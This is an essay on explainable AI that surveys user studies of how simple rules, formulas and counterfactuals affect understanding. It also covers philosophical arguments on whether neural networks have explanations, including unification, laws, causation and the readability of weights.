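So far, only small networks have circuits and proofs that cover every input. For large models, users mostly have the first three results, and these can fail in the cases where a user most wants an answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for password-stealing software that somebody had hidden behind jumbled capital letters. Ameisen and colleagues drew the graph and found that nearly all the nodes on the jumbled words were error terms, so they could not trace what had caused the refusal. Because the error terms are visible, the user can at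 least tell that the explanation is incomplete.

A graph shows only active features, so it doesn't indicate when an inactive feature explains an answer. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that features for well-known people switch off. When this happens by mistake, the model may invent facts about a person, and the graph of its answer omits the "can't answer" features that were switched off. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about a made-up "Michael Batkin". A user with a single graph would need to know which second prompt to try.

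## Do people understand a network better when the explanation is simpler?

Researchers prune trees, shorten feature lists and trim attribution graphs on the assumption that people understand more when they have less to read. Erasmus and colleagues leave it to the social sciences to determine what makes an explanation understandable.

### Tasks that reveal understanding

Researchers can ask people whether an explanation seems clear, but they learn more by giving them something to do with it. Suppose a reader knows only that the small network returns the distance of its input from zero, and that a railway uses it to work out how many minutes apart two station clocks are. A researcher could set four tasks:

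1. Predict an output. For the input −7, the answer is 7.
2. Answer a what-if question. If the input rose from −3 to −2, the output would fall by 1.
3. Spot an error. If one clock shows 23:58 and the other 00:01, the network returns 1,437, although the clocks are three minutes apart.
4. Make a decision, such as whether to send someone to reset the clocks.

The explanation is enough for a reader to make predictions and answer what-if questions. To spot the error, the reader also has to know that clocks start again at midnight, which isn't part of any explanation of the network.

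### Shorter rules and fewer new ideas

In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), Narayanan, Chen and colleagues asked people to check whether a recommendation followed from a set of rules. The rules described the tastes or illnesses of imaginary aliens, so participants could not rely on what they already knew. One rule might be that an alien wants fruit and grains on windy weekends, with "windy" defined as a day when the alien is coughing or checking the news. The team recruited 600 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and analysed the answers of 452.

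Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, recruited 900 people, analysed the responses of 367, and added prediction and what-if questions. Both teams varied the length of rule sets from two to ten lines and the number of new concepts, such as "windy", from one to five. The table shows how many seconds each change added to the time people took to answer correctly.

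| Change to the rules | 2018, food | 2018, medicine | 2019, food | 2019, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more item in each conclusion | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 8.4 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| One more repetition of a condition | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Concepts written out in place, without a name | −15.3 | −11.8 | −7.9 | −13.0 |

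Going from one new concept to five added 18 to 34 seconds in 2018 and about 24 seconds in 2019. Going from two lines to ten added 26 to 30 seconds in 2018 but only eight or nine in 2019, so the effect of extra length is much less certain than that of new concepts. Repeating conditions added little time.

Both teams expected names to help, because people remember more when they can group items into familiar units. But participants were faster when "coughing or checking the news" appeared in full wherever it applied, rather than being replaced by a name. Every question described a new alien with new rules, so participants had to learn each definition and then used it only once or twice. A radiologist, by contrast, learns the word "heterogeneous" once and uses it for years. The result probably applies to someone reading an unfamiliar explanation for the first time, such as a graph full of newly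 labelled features, and less to an explanation in daily use.

Simpler rules made people faster but hardly more accurate. Lage and colleagues found that length, new concepts and repetition had no significant effect on how many answers were correct. They told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, so harder rules mostly slowed them down. They also excluded almost everyone who failed the practice questions, which helps explain why 533 of the 900 recruits were left out of the analysis. Some of those people were rushing to get paid, but others may have been those who most needed simple rules.

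The type of question mattered more than the form of the rules. In the experiments on length, the odds of answering a what-if question correctly were about a quarter of the odds of making a correct prediction when the rules concerned medicine, and less than a fifth when they concerned food. So people who can predict a system's answer may still struggle to say what would change it.

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019), 1,000 people worked out the outputs of models that researchers usually consider interpretable, and then the outputs after small changes to the input. They made more mistakes as the number of operations rose. For the absolute value network, following both units takes seven operations (four multiplications, two rectifications and an addition), while the rule "drop the minus sign" takes one or two.

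Counting operations also suggests that trees and linear models suit different tasks. To predict an output, a reader makes three comparisons with a tree that has three questions on each path, but 50 multiplications and 49 additions with a weighted sum of 50 inputs. If one input then rises by 2, the weighted sum changes by twice that input's weight, which takes one multiplication to work out, while the reader of the tree may have to follow a new path from the top.

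### When people can see the formula

The alien experiments tested whether people could follow an explanation, not whether they made good use of the system behind it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested how well people use a model in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), which reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and its formula was either visible or hidden. All the models gave the same rounded predictions for the apartments used to compare the groups, so any difference came from how the model was presented.

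In the first experiment, 1,250 people practiced on ten apartments and then saw twelve more. For each of the twelve, those with a model guessed its prediction, saw it, and then estimated the price themselves. People who saw the formula with two features were best at guessing the model's predictions. They also reported slightly more confidence in the model than people who saw eight features and no formula. But they did not follow its predictions any more closely, even though the model was more accurate than the participants' own estimates on typical apartments.

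The last two apartments tested whether people would correct the model's mistakes. In the two-feature formula, each bathroom adds $350,000, each square foot adds $1,000, and the number of bedrooms has no effect. For an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the model adds $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, so its prediction is far too high. People who could see a formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. The second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

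The researchers suspected that the numbers in the formula distracted people from how unusual the apartment was, but people may also have stayed close to the model's excessive price because they had just worked it out. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and the visible formula no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. In the fourth, with 800 people, the visible formula made them worse again, but the difference essentially disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

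The participants who were best at predicting the model's prices were also among the worst at correcting them. The researchers, however, found the flaw by reading the formula and designed the trap apartments around it. They had time to work out where a fixed price per bathroom would go wrong, while the participants were estimating one price after another. A visible formula may therefore help an auditor who looks for faults in advance more than a user who has to notice them during a routine task.

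Showing people more of a model also backfired when the model had many features. In the first two experiments, people who saw the formula with eight features predicted the model's output less accurately than any other group, including those who saw no formula. The researchers had not planned to test this, but it appeared in both experiments.

### One case or a general rule?

Páez reviews several experiments that bear on whether people learn more from explanations of single cases or from general ones. In a 2020 study by Ahmed Alqaraawi and colleagues, saliency maps helped people very little in predicting a network's output for new images. In 2021, Jasper van der Waa and colleagues tested whether explanations helped people identify the factor that decided a system's advice and predict its advice in new situations. People who saw only counterfactuals ("the advice would have been different if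 ...") did no better on either task than people who saw no explanation. Rules helped people identify the deciding factor but not predict new advice.

Páez concludes that users need a general model of the system, such as a small decision tree, and cannot build one from isolated cases. These experiments support the claim about isolated cases better than the claim that a general model helps, because the rules also failed to improve predictions. Explanations of single cases can still work well for other tasks. For example, they helped students notice that the husky classifier relied on snow.

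### The explanation game

If different tasks favour different explanations, nobody can rank explanations without knowing who will use them and for what. Watson and Floridi's framework, which they call the explanation game, includes the user in the scoring. Alice wants to know why a model gave a certain output, and Bob helps her. He fits a simpler model to the original, and she asks him what would happen if various inputs changed, until she can answer such questions herself. The explanation then gets three scores:

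- Accuracy depends on how far Bob's simpler model differs from the original.
- Simplicity depends on how far Alice's own answers differ from Bob's model.
- Relevance is the benefit Alice can expect from her best choice once she has heard the explanation.

Here, an explanation is simpler for a person if they can apply it more accurately, regardless of its length. If Alice applies a ten-line rule correctly and gets a two-line formula wrong, the rule is simpler for her.

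The bank that lends to anyone with a high income or a guarantor shows why relevance needs its own score. It refuses a woman who has neither. "Your income is too low" and "you have no guarantor" are equally accurate and equally easy to follow, but if she cannot earn more this year and her sister would act as guarantor, only the second helps her get the loan. A weakness of the relevance score is that good news raises the benefit Alice expects, so a comforting explanation can score higher than a discouraging one. Only the accuracy score penalizes a comforting explanation for being false.

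Two users can also rightly prefer different explanations of the same network. Suppose the absolute value network receives the number of hours, between −1 and 1, by which one clock is ahead of another. One user has a tree with four leaves, which can be wrong by up to 15 minutes, and another has a tree with 16 leaves, which can be wrong by up to 3.75 minutes. Suppose also that people never misread the four-leaf tree, but pick a neighbouring leaf in the 16-leaf tree once in 20 attempts.

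A guard has to report any clocks that are more than half an hour apart. The small tree returns either 15 or 45 minutes and is always on the correct side of 30, so the guard gains nothing from the larger tree and would sometimes misread it. An engineer needs the gap to within five minutes, which only the larger tree gives. Even if she reads a neighbouring row by mistake, she is wrong by at most 11.25 minutes, less than the small tree's largest error. Neither tree is better on both accuracy and simplicity, so both lie on the Pareto frontier, the set of options that nobody can improve in one respect without making them worse in another.

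The game requires Alice to state her options, how much she values each result and how likely she thinks each cause is, and then to update her beliefs perfectly. Few patients or loan applicants could do this, although a team of people with software could take her role.

### Understanding as an ability

Páez thinks the theory behind the typology is mistaken about explanation and prefers to start from understanding. On his definition, someone understands a system if they can use what they know about it, for example to say what would happen if things were different, to repair it or to profit from it. According to de Regt, whom Páez follows, a student who knows that carbon dioxide causes global warming understands the warming only if she also grasps how carbon dioxide causes it, which requires a theory or model that includes the greenhouse effect.

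This lets researchers test understanding, as in the experiments above. It also means that an explanation does not have to be true. Páez adopts the philosopher Catherine Elgin's phrase "true enough" for simple models that imitate a network, and compares them to tools. If a doctor can use a small decision tree to predict a network's answers and see what would change them, she has gained understanding from it, even though the tree's answers sometimes differ from the network's.

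But a false explanation also leads to some false what-if answers. By Páez's standard, a reader of the tree with eight leaves understands how large the absolute value network's outputs are but not how they respond to small changes in the input. Páez can accept this because he holds that the standard for understanding depends on context. On this view, a simple model is true enough only for particular questions.

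The definition needs another limit, since anyone who can run the network can answer every what-if question about it without understanding it. De Regt's own test avoids this problem because it rules out exact calculation.

In the apartment experiments, the people who could best predict the model were no better at using it than people who never saw its formula. They understood the model better if understanding means being able to predict it, but not if it means using it successfully. Páez accepts that there is no single benchmark for understanding, so a claim that an explanation "improves understanding" is incomplete without saying which ability improved.

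### Is simplicity a good stand-in?

Erasmus and colleagues warn that the widespread assumption that only simple or linear models are understandable could limit the field too early. They think people assume this because they want the same explanations to suit doctors, patients and the general public. For such a mixed audience, simplicity may be the only available substitute for understanding, and the demand for explainable networks becomes a demand for simple and possibly weak ones.

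They also say that some studies show people doing well with rule lists and linear models, and cite the two alien experiments. Both experiments compared rule sets only with other rule sets, so they show which rules are faster to use, not that rules are easier to understand than linear models or anything else. The apartment experiments did use linear models, but being linear did not by itself make a model easy to predict. People found one with two visible features easy to predict and one with eight very hard.

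Earlier studies cited by Lage and colleagues support the warning. People sometimes found larger models easier to interpret, and in one study they needed a complete explanation to form an accurate picture of a recommendation system. Ideas of what is understandable also change. Páez, drawing on de Regt, recounts that seventeenth-century physicists thought a theory of motion made sense only if bodies acted on each other by contact. After Newton's theory of gravity succeeded, later physicists accepted action at a distance.

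Restricting explanations to linear models would also exclude some very simple ones. The rule "drop the minus sign" is exact and shorter than any of the trees with fixed outputs, but it is not linear. The guard and the engineer would both do better with it than with either tree.

Erasmus and colleagues suggest instead adding "simplifying complexity" in the form of interpretation methods. But the apartment experiments give a reason for caution, because extra information about the model often made people worse at their task. Short explanations have worked best for helping people predict the model's output, while a warning about unusual cases helped them notice its mistakes more than a visible formula did.

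Developers can easily count the lines of a rule or the leaves of a decision tree, but testing whether people understand an explanation takes hundreds of participants and a realistic task. Páez cites a 2021 survey by Mark Keane and colleagues, which found that only 36 of 117 papers evaluating counterfactual explanations had tested them on people.

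## Does every network have an explanation to start from?

Erasmus and colleagues define interpretation as starting from an explanation that somebody finds hard to understand. If a network were too complex to have an explanation, there would be nothing to interpret. Erasmus and colleagues rule this out with their indefeasibility thesis, which holds that adding complexity to an explanation does not make the phenomenon less explainable.

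### The argument under each account

On the deductive account, an explanation is a deduction from laws, and it remains one when added detail makes it longer. For example, an explanation of why a magnet makes a steel ball roll still holds after a physicist adds the friction and the exact distance.

Erasmus and colleagues hold that a useless addition makes an explanation worse but doesn't stop it from being an explanation. For example, someone might explain why a spoonful of salt dissolved and add that a magician had hexed it. Replacing the premise "all salt dissolves" with "only hexed salt dissolves" does destroy the explanation, but because the new premise is false, not because it is complex. They add that the complexity of accurate networks is not irrelevant in the way the hex is.

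The small network casts some doubt on this. For the input −3, the positive unit returns 0, so its output weight could be 50 instead of 1 and the output would still be 3. The four-line explanation still includes that weight. A full deduction of one mammogram's grade similarly includes many multiplications by zero. Philosophers who think that irrelevant premises spoil an explanation could therefore reject the full list of weights as an explanation. But the output still has an explanation, because we can drop premises one at a time until the conclusion needs all the rest.

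The thesis is weakest for the statistical account, where new facts can lower the probability of the thing explained. Erasmus and colleagues claim that the result is still an explanation, but this conflicts with one of their own examples. A mutation in the gene BRCA1 raises a woman's risk of breast cancer and can help explain why she has it, but they write that the mutation could not explain the cancer if the probability were lower.

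On the causal and mechanistic accounts, extra detail does no harm. Some natural systems may be hard to explain in these ways because their parts interact too heavily for anyone to separate them. Erasmus and colleagues reply that this problem does not arise for networks, because we can always describe their units and connections.

Even where the argument works, the thesis guarantees less than it seems to. It is about adding complexity to an existing explanation, but the mammogram network never had a simple explanation that grew. We know the network has an explanation because we can construct one from the weights, the pixels and the arithmetic. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this record of every step the "straightforward explanation", and every network has one for every input. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) counts it as valid but not good, because it is so complex. Erasmus and colleagues use the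 thesis to show that networks have explanations, but it is the record of steps that shows this.

### Explanation as unification

Erasmus and colleagues left out one well-known account on which complexity does matter. Kitcher argued, in *Explanatory Unification* (1981) and later work, that science explains by deriving many conclusions from a few patterns of argument. A pattern is an argument with blanks and instructions for filling them. For example, in "organisms with two copies of A develop P", one instruction is to replace A with the name of a gene variant. A set of patterns unifies better the more conclusions follow from it, the fewer patterns it contains, and the stricter its instructions are. Newton's mechanics does well on all three counts, because the same few laws, filled in with masses, positions and velocities, give the orbits of planets, the path of a thrown ball and the tides.

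Prasetya's *ANNs and Unifying Explanations* (2022) applies these criteria to the mammogram network. The instructions are strict, since only pixel values can go into the blanks. But the conclusions cover only images of breast tissue, and each of the millions of weights counts as a premise. Prasetya concludes that the network has no unifying explanation, but grants that the thesis holds on the four accounts that Erasmus and colleagues discuss.

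Erasmus and Brunet reply that a derivation from a less unifying set of patterns is still an explanation, only a less impressive one. This is hard to reconcile with Kitcher's account. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a derivation is a good or acceptable explanation on that account only if it belongs to the set that unifies our beliefs best. We can deduce a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow does not explain the height. Kitcher uses this condition to rule out the shadow, because a set of patterns that includes derivations from shadows unifies less well. If derivations from less unifying sets also count as explanations, then the shadow does explain the height.

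Their second reply is better. They argue that unification is a standard for whole theories, so we should not ask how much a single network unifies. Nobody faults Newton's explanation of Mars's position for covering only Mars. We should ask instead whether an explanation follows a pattern that also works elsewhere.

They add that research on networks does have such patterns. Gradient descent, the standard training method, applies to many systems, and researchers can distil many different networks into trees. This is not enough for their argument. Gradient descent helps explain how a network got its weights, and each network's distilled tree has its own questions and thresholds. We can't tell from either whether the long deduction of one patient's grade follows a unifying pattern.

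A stronger reply starts from Prasetya's own example. In Newton's mechanics, the mass of Mars is a number that fills a blank, not a premise pattern. If we treat the weights the same way, the mammogram network needs fewer than ten kinds of step, such as "add up the weighted inputs", "replace negative sums with zero" and "choose the highest score". These steps also apply to networks that sort clothing or recognise dogs, so the range of conclusions is no longer narrow.

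The explanations still differ in how many numbers have to go into the blanks. The sun and eight planets need 63 (nine masses, 27 coordinates and 27 components of velocity), while the mammogram network needs about 11.2 million. None of Kitcher's three criteria depends on this count, so Prasetya's conclusion does not follow from those criteria. But under the unifying pattern, the explanation for every patient is that the arithmetic came out that way. The pattern unifies facts about computation and explains nothing about breast tissue, which is probably why calling it a unifying explanation sounds wrong.

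Prasetya leaves open only one possibility, deriving the weights from a smaller set of principles. Deriving them from the training process, the obvious candidate, would take more numbers than there are weights. The 41,479 training images have about 50,000 pixels each, or roughly 2.1 billion numbers in total, almost 190 times the number of weights.

Prasetya suggests replacing the question "are AI systems explainable?" with "in what sense are they explainable?", and Erasmus and Brunet agree.

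### Does a whole model have an explanation?

Páez makes a broader attack in *Axe the X in XAI*, which appeared as a preprint in March 2024 and then in Durán and Pozzi's collection *Philosophy of Science for Machine Learning* (2026). Erasmus and colleagues do not seem to have replied in print.

Páez argues that the claim that networks are explainable is either trivial or false. It is trivial if an explanation is whatever produced the output, whether or not anyone can describe it, and false if it means that somebody can always give a true description. Erasmus and colleagues reject the trivial reading because people who call for explainable AI want an account that a person can give. So they have to defend the reading that Páez considers false.

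The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the deductive account as covering general regularities as well as single facts. It can explain, for example, why light obeys the law of refraction. Páez's claim that the four accounts explain only single facts is therefore historically too strong. If it were right, a whole model would have no explanation, and a global interpretation would have nothing to start from. Hempel and Oppenheim did leave one problem unsolved, which is that some derivations of laws explain nothing. Kepler's laws of planetary motion follow from Kepler's laws combined with Boyle's law of gases, but this derivation doesn't explain why planets move as they do.

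The small network does not seem to have this problem. Its output is always the distance of the input from zero, and this follows from the formula ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) by considering positive and negative inputs in turn. The formula does not just repeat that conclusion and add something unrelated. Erasmus and colleagues also have an easier answer, because they treat the explanandum for a whole function as a set of outputs, each of which is a single fact with its own deduction.

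Páez has a stronger case on the statistical account, because Hempel designed it for single events and Erasmus and colleagues apply it to the network's overall accuracy. Hempel had a separate form of explanation for statistical regularities, in which a narrower regularity is deduced from a more general statistical law. Nobody knows a law from which the network's 77% agreement with radiologists would follow. Facts about the training procedure and the images make the figure less surprising, but they are not an explanation of either kind.

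### Is a list of weights a law?

In the deductive explanation of a grade, the weights and the rule for using them take the place of Newton's laws. Páez replies that Hempel would not have accepted them as laws, because a law has to be general and cannot merely summarize a finite number of particular facts. One of Hempel's examples is the statement that all members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald. Even if it is true, it does not explain why any of them is bald. A list of weights seems to be a similar summary of facts about one object.

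The list is like the statement about the school board, which gives us no reason to think that a new member would be bald. The rule, "For every x, the network outputs ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)", does cover inputs that nobody has tried. But it mentions one particular network, and Hempel did not allow laws to refer to particular things. We could split the rule into a general part, that any system that adds ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) returns the absolute value of x, and a particular part, that this network is such a system.

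But the general part is then a mathematical theorem, and a valid deduction stays valid if we remove a theorem from its premises. Hempel required a law that the deduction needs, so on a strict reading the explanation has no such law. It does have one if the explanandum is physical. To explain why the hospital's screen showed the word "dense", we need the regularity that this computer carries out its program correctly.

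Philosophers disagree about how strict to be about what counts as a law. For example, Mendel's law of segregation gives each of the two variants of a gene an even chance of ending up in a given egg or sperm cell. Biologists use it routinely even though it has exceptions. Some philosophers call it a law, and others hold that it explains without being one. On either view the explanation still holds, and Páez's objection mainly affects whether Hempel's label applies to it.

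### Causes or arithmetic?

Erasmus and colleagues describe a network's layers as carrying out causal processes and the signals between units as causal interactions. Páez objects that Salmon's account is about physical processes, such as a moving ball that passes on momentum, while the units of a network pass on numbers. Páez rejects the new mechanist account for the same reason.

In *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, Buijsman (2026) agrees that the causal-mechanical account fails. A network is software, and software is an abstract specification that many different computers can carry out, so strictly speaking the causes are in the computers, not in the network.

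Páez thinks that the causes in the computer don't help either, because nobody could match the electronic events to the network's operations. This seems too pessimistic, since a programmer can stop a run at any point and read the value of any unit. An objection to Salmon's account gives a better reason to ignore the electronics. Even if we could trace all of the roughly 6 × 10²³ molecules in a mole of gas, we would miss that a great many other paths would have led to the same pressure. Likewise, a record of the currents in one chip doesn't show that any working chip would have given the same grade.

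Buijsman argues that networks have explanations that aren't causal. The input explains the output because a different input could have given a different output. This extends Woodward's account of causal explanation, which Erasmus and colleagues set aside, to mathematics. Páez also finds Woodward's approach more natural for networks. On this account, the record of every step would still be an explanation, since anyone who has the weights can work out what the output would have been with a different input or weight.

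One difficulty is that equations work in both directions and explanations do not. Some philosophers answer that an output does not determine its input. The small network's output 3 could have come from 3 or −3. But if we change the sign of the negative unit's output weight, the network returns its input unchanged, so the output 3 can only have come from 3. We would still not say that the output explains the input. Buijsman's solution is that a computer has to carry out the steps in order. Changing the input changes the output, but overwriting the output at the end does not change the input. The explanation therefore gets its direction from the physical runs, even though it is mathematical.

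Some mathematical explanations cover many models at once without following the steps of any. Suppose more women than men carry a disease, and a test estimates each person's chance of being a carrier. Buijsman cites a theorem by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that, except in special circumstances, the estimates will be systematically too high or too low for one sex, or the average estimate will differ between healthy women and healthy men, or between female and male carriers. If a hospital removes one of these faults and finds another, the theorem explains why, whatever model the hospital uses. This is further evidence against the claim that only single outputs have explanations.

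### Who can read the weights?

Páez also argues that nobody can verify which weights a network uses in its hidden layers, so nobody can know that an explanation based on them is true. If this were right, it would be the most serious objection, because the straightforward explanation consists largely of weights.

The argument relies on identifiability. A model is identifiable if enough training data would rule out all but one setting of its weights. The small network is not identifiable. If we swap its two units, or double a unit's input weight and halve its output weight, every output stays the same, so we could not distinguish these versions with any amount of data about inputs and outputs.

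But the people who trained the network have its weights in a file, so they do not have to infer them from data. For the small network, the file contains four numbers. A layer is "hidden" only in the sense that it lies between the input and the output. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, the situation is almost the reverse of the one Páez describes, because researchers have complete access to a network's formal properties, to any precision they like, and still do not understand it.

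The objection does apply to people outside the company that owns a model, because they cannot see the true explanation that the company has. A defendant whom COMPAS has scored cannot inspect the model's inner workings, and neither can a researcher who can only send text to a commercial language model.

Páez similarly argues that even someone who could see all the weights would not know how to connect them with the features of an image. This counts against Erasmus and colleagues only if an explanation has to produce understanding, which they deny.

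### The typology without the thesis

Páez would prefer researchers to speak of "understandable AI" and stop looking for a definition of explanation. If they did, the three distinctions would need new definitions, because Erasmus and colleagues define them as relations between explanations. We could define them for descriptions of a network instead, where a description is anything from which a person or a program can work out answers about the network, such as its weights, a tree or a rule:

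1. An interpretation turns one description into another that is meant to be easier to understand.
2. It is partial if the new description answers the same question about the same cases, and total if the question or the cases change.
3. It is local if the new description covers only some of the cases, and global if it covers all of them.
4. It is approximative if the new answers are within a stated error of the old ones, and isomorphic if they are always the same.

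The definition of approximation hardly changes, because Erasmus and colleagues already define it as a relation between two functions. The distinction between local and global interpretation now depends on a set of cases instead of a set of explained outputs. The distinction between total and partial interpretation changes most, because a question has to replace the explanandum. Räz separates questions about a model from questions about its data or its training, which would help to specify that question.

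These definitions require only a correct description to start from, which the people who built the network always have. They don't depend on the indefeasibility thesis or any theory of explanation. They also help explain what an outsider is doing when she uses LIME on a secret model. On Erasmus and colleagues' definition, it is unclear what she is interpreting, since she has never seen an explanation of the model. On the new definitions, she starts from the description she does have, a record of inputs and outputs.

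A drawback is that some useless descriptions now qualify. One example is a table of the small network's outputs for all whole numbers from −1,000 to 1,000. Turning it into a chart would count as a partial, global and isomorphic interpretation, but neither the table nor the chart would explain why −3 gives 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about bird guides, which can describe a species accurately without explaining how it came to have its features. Erasmus and colleagues' definition excludes the table because the entry for −3 only repeats the fact that needs explaining.

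We could exclude the table without a theory of explanation by requiring that a description also answer questions about cases it does not list. This is close to Páez's test of understanding, which is whether people can use what they know. *Put it to the Test* defends a similar condition for science. It argues that the outputs of explanation methods can lead to genuine scientific understanding, and that researchers should make them testable for this purpose. The rule "drop the minus sign" meets this condition because it predicts that the input −1,001, which the table does not list, will give 1,001, and anyone can run the network to check.
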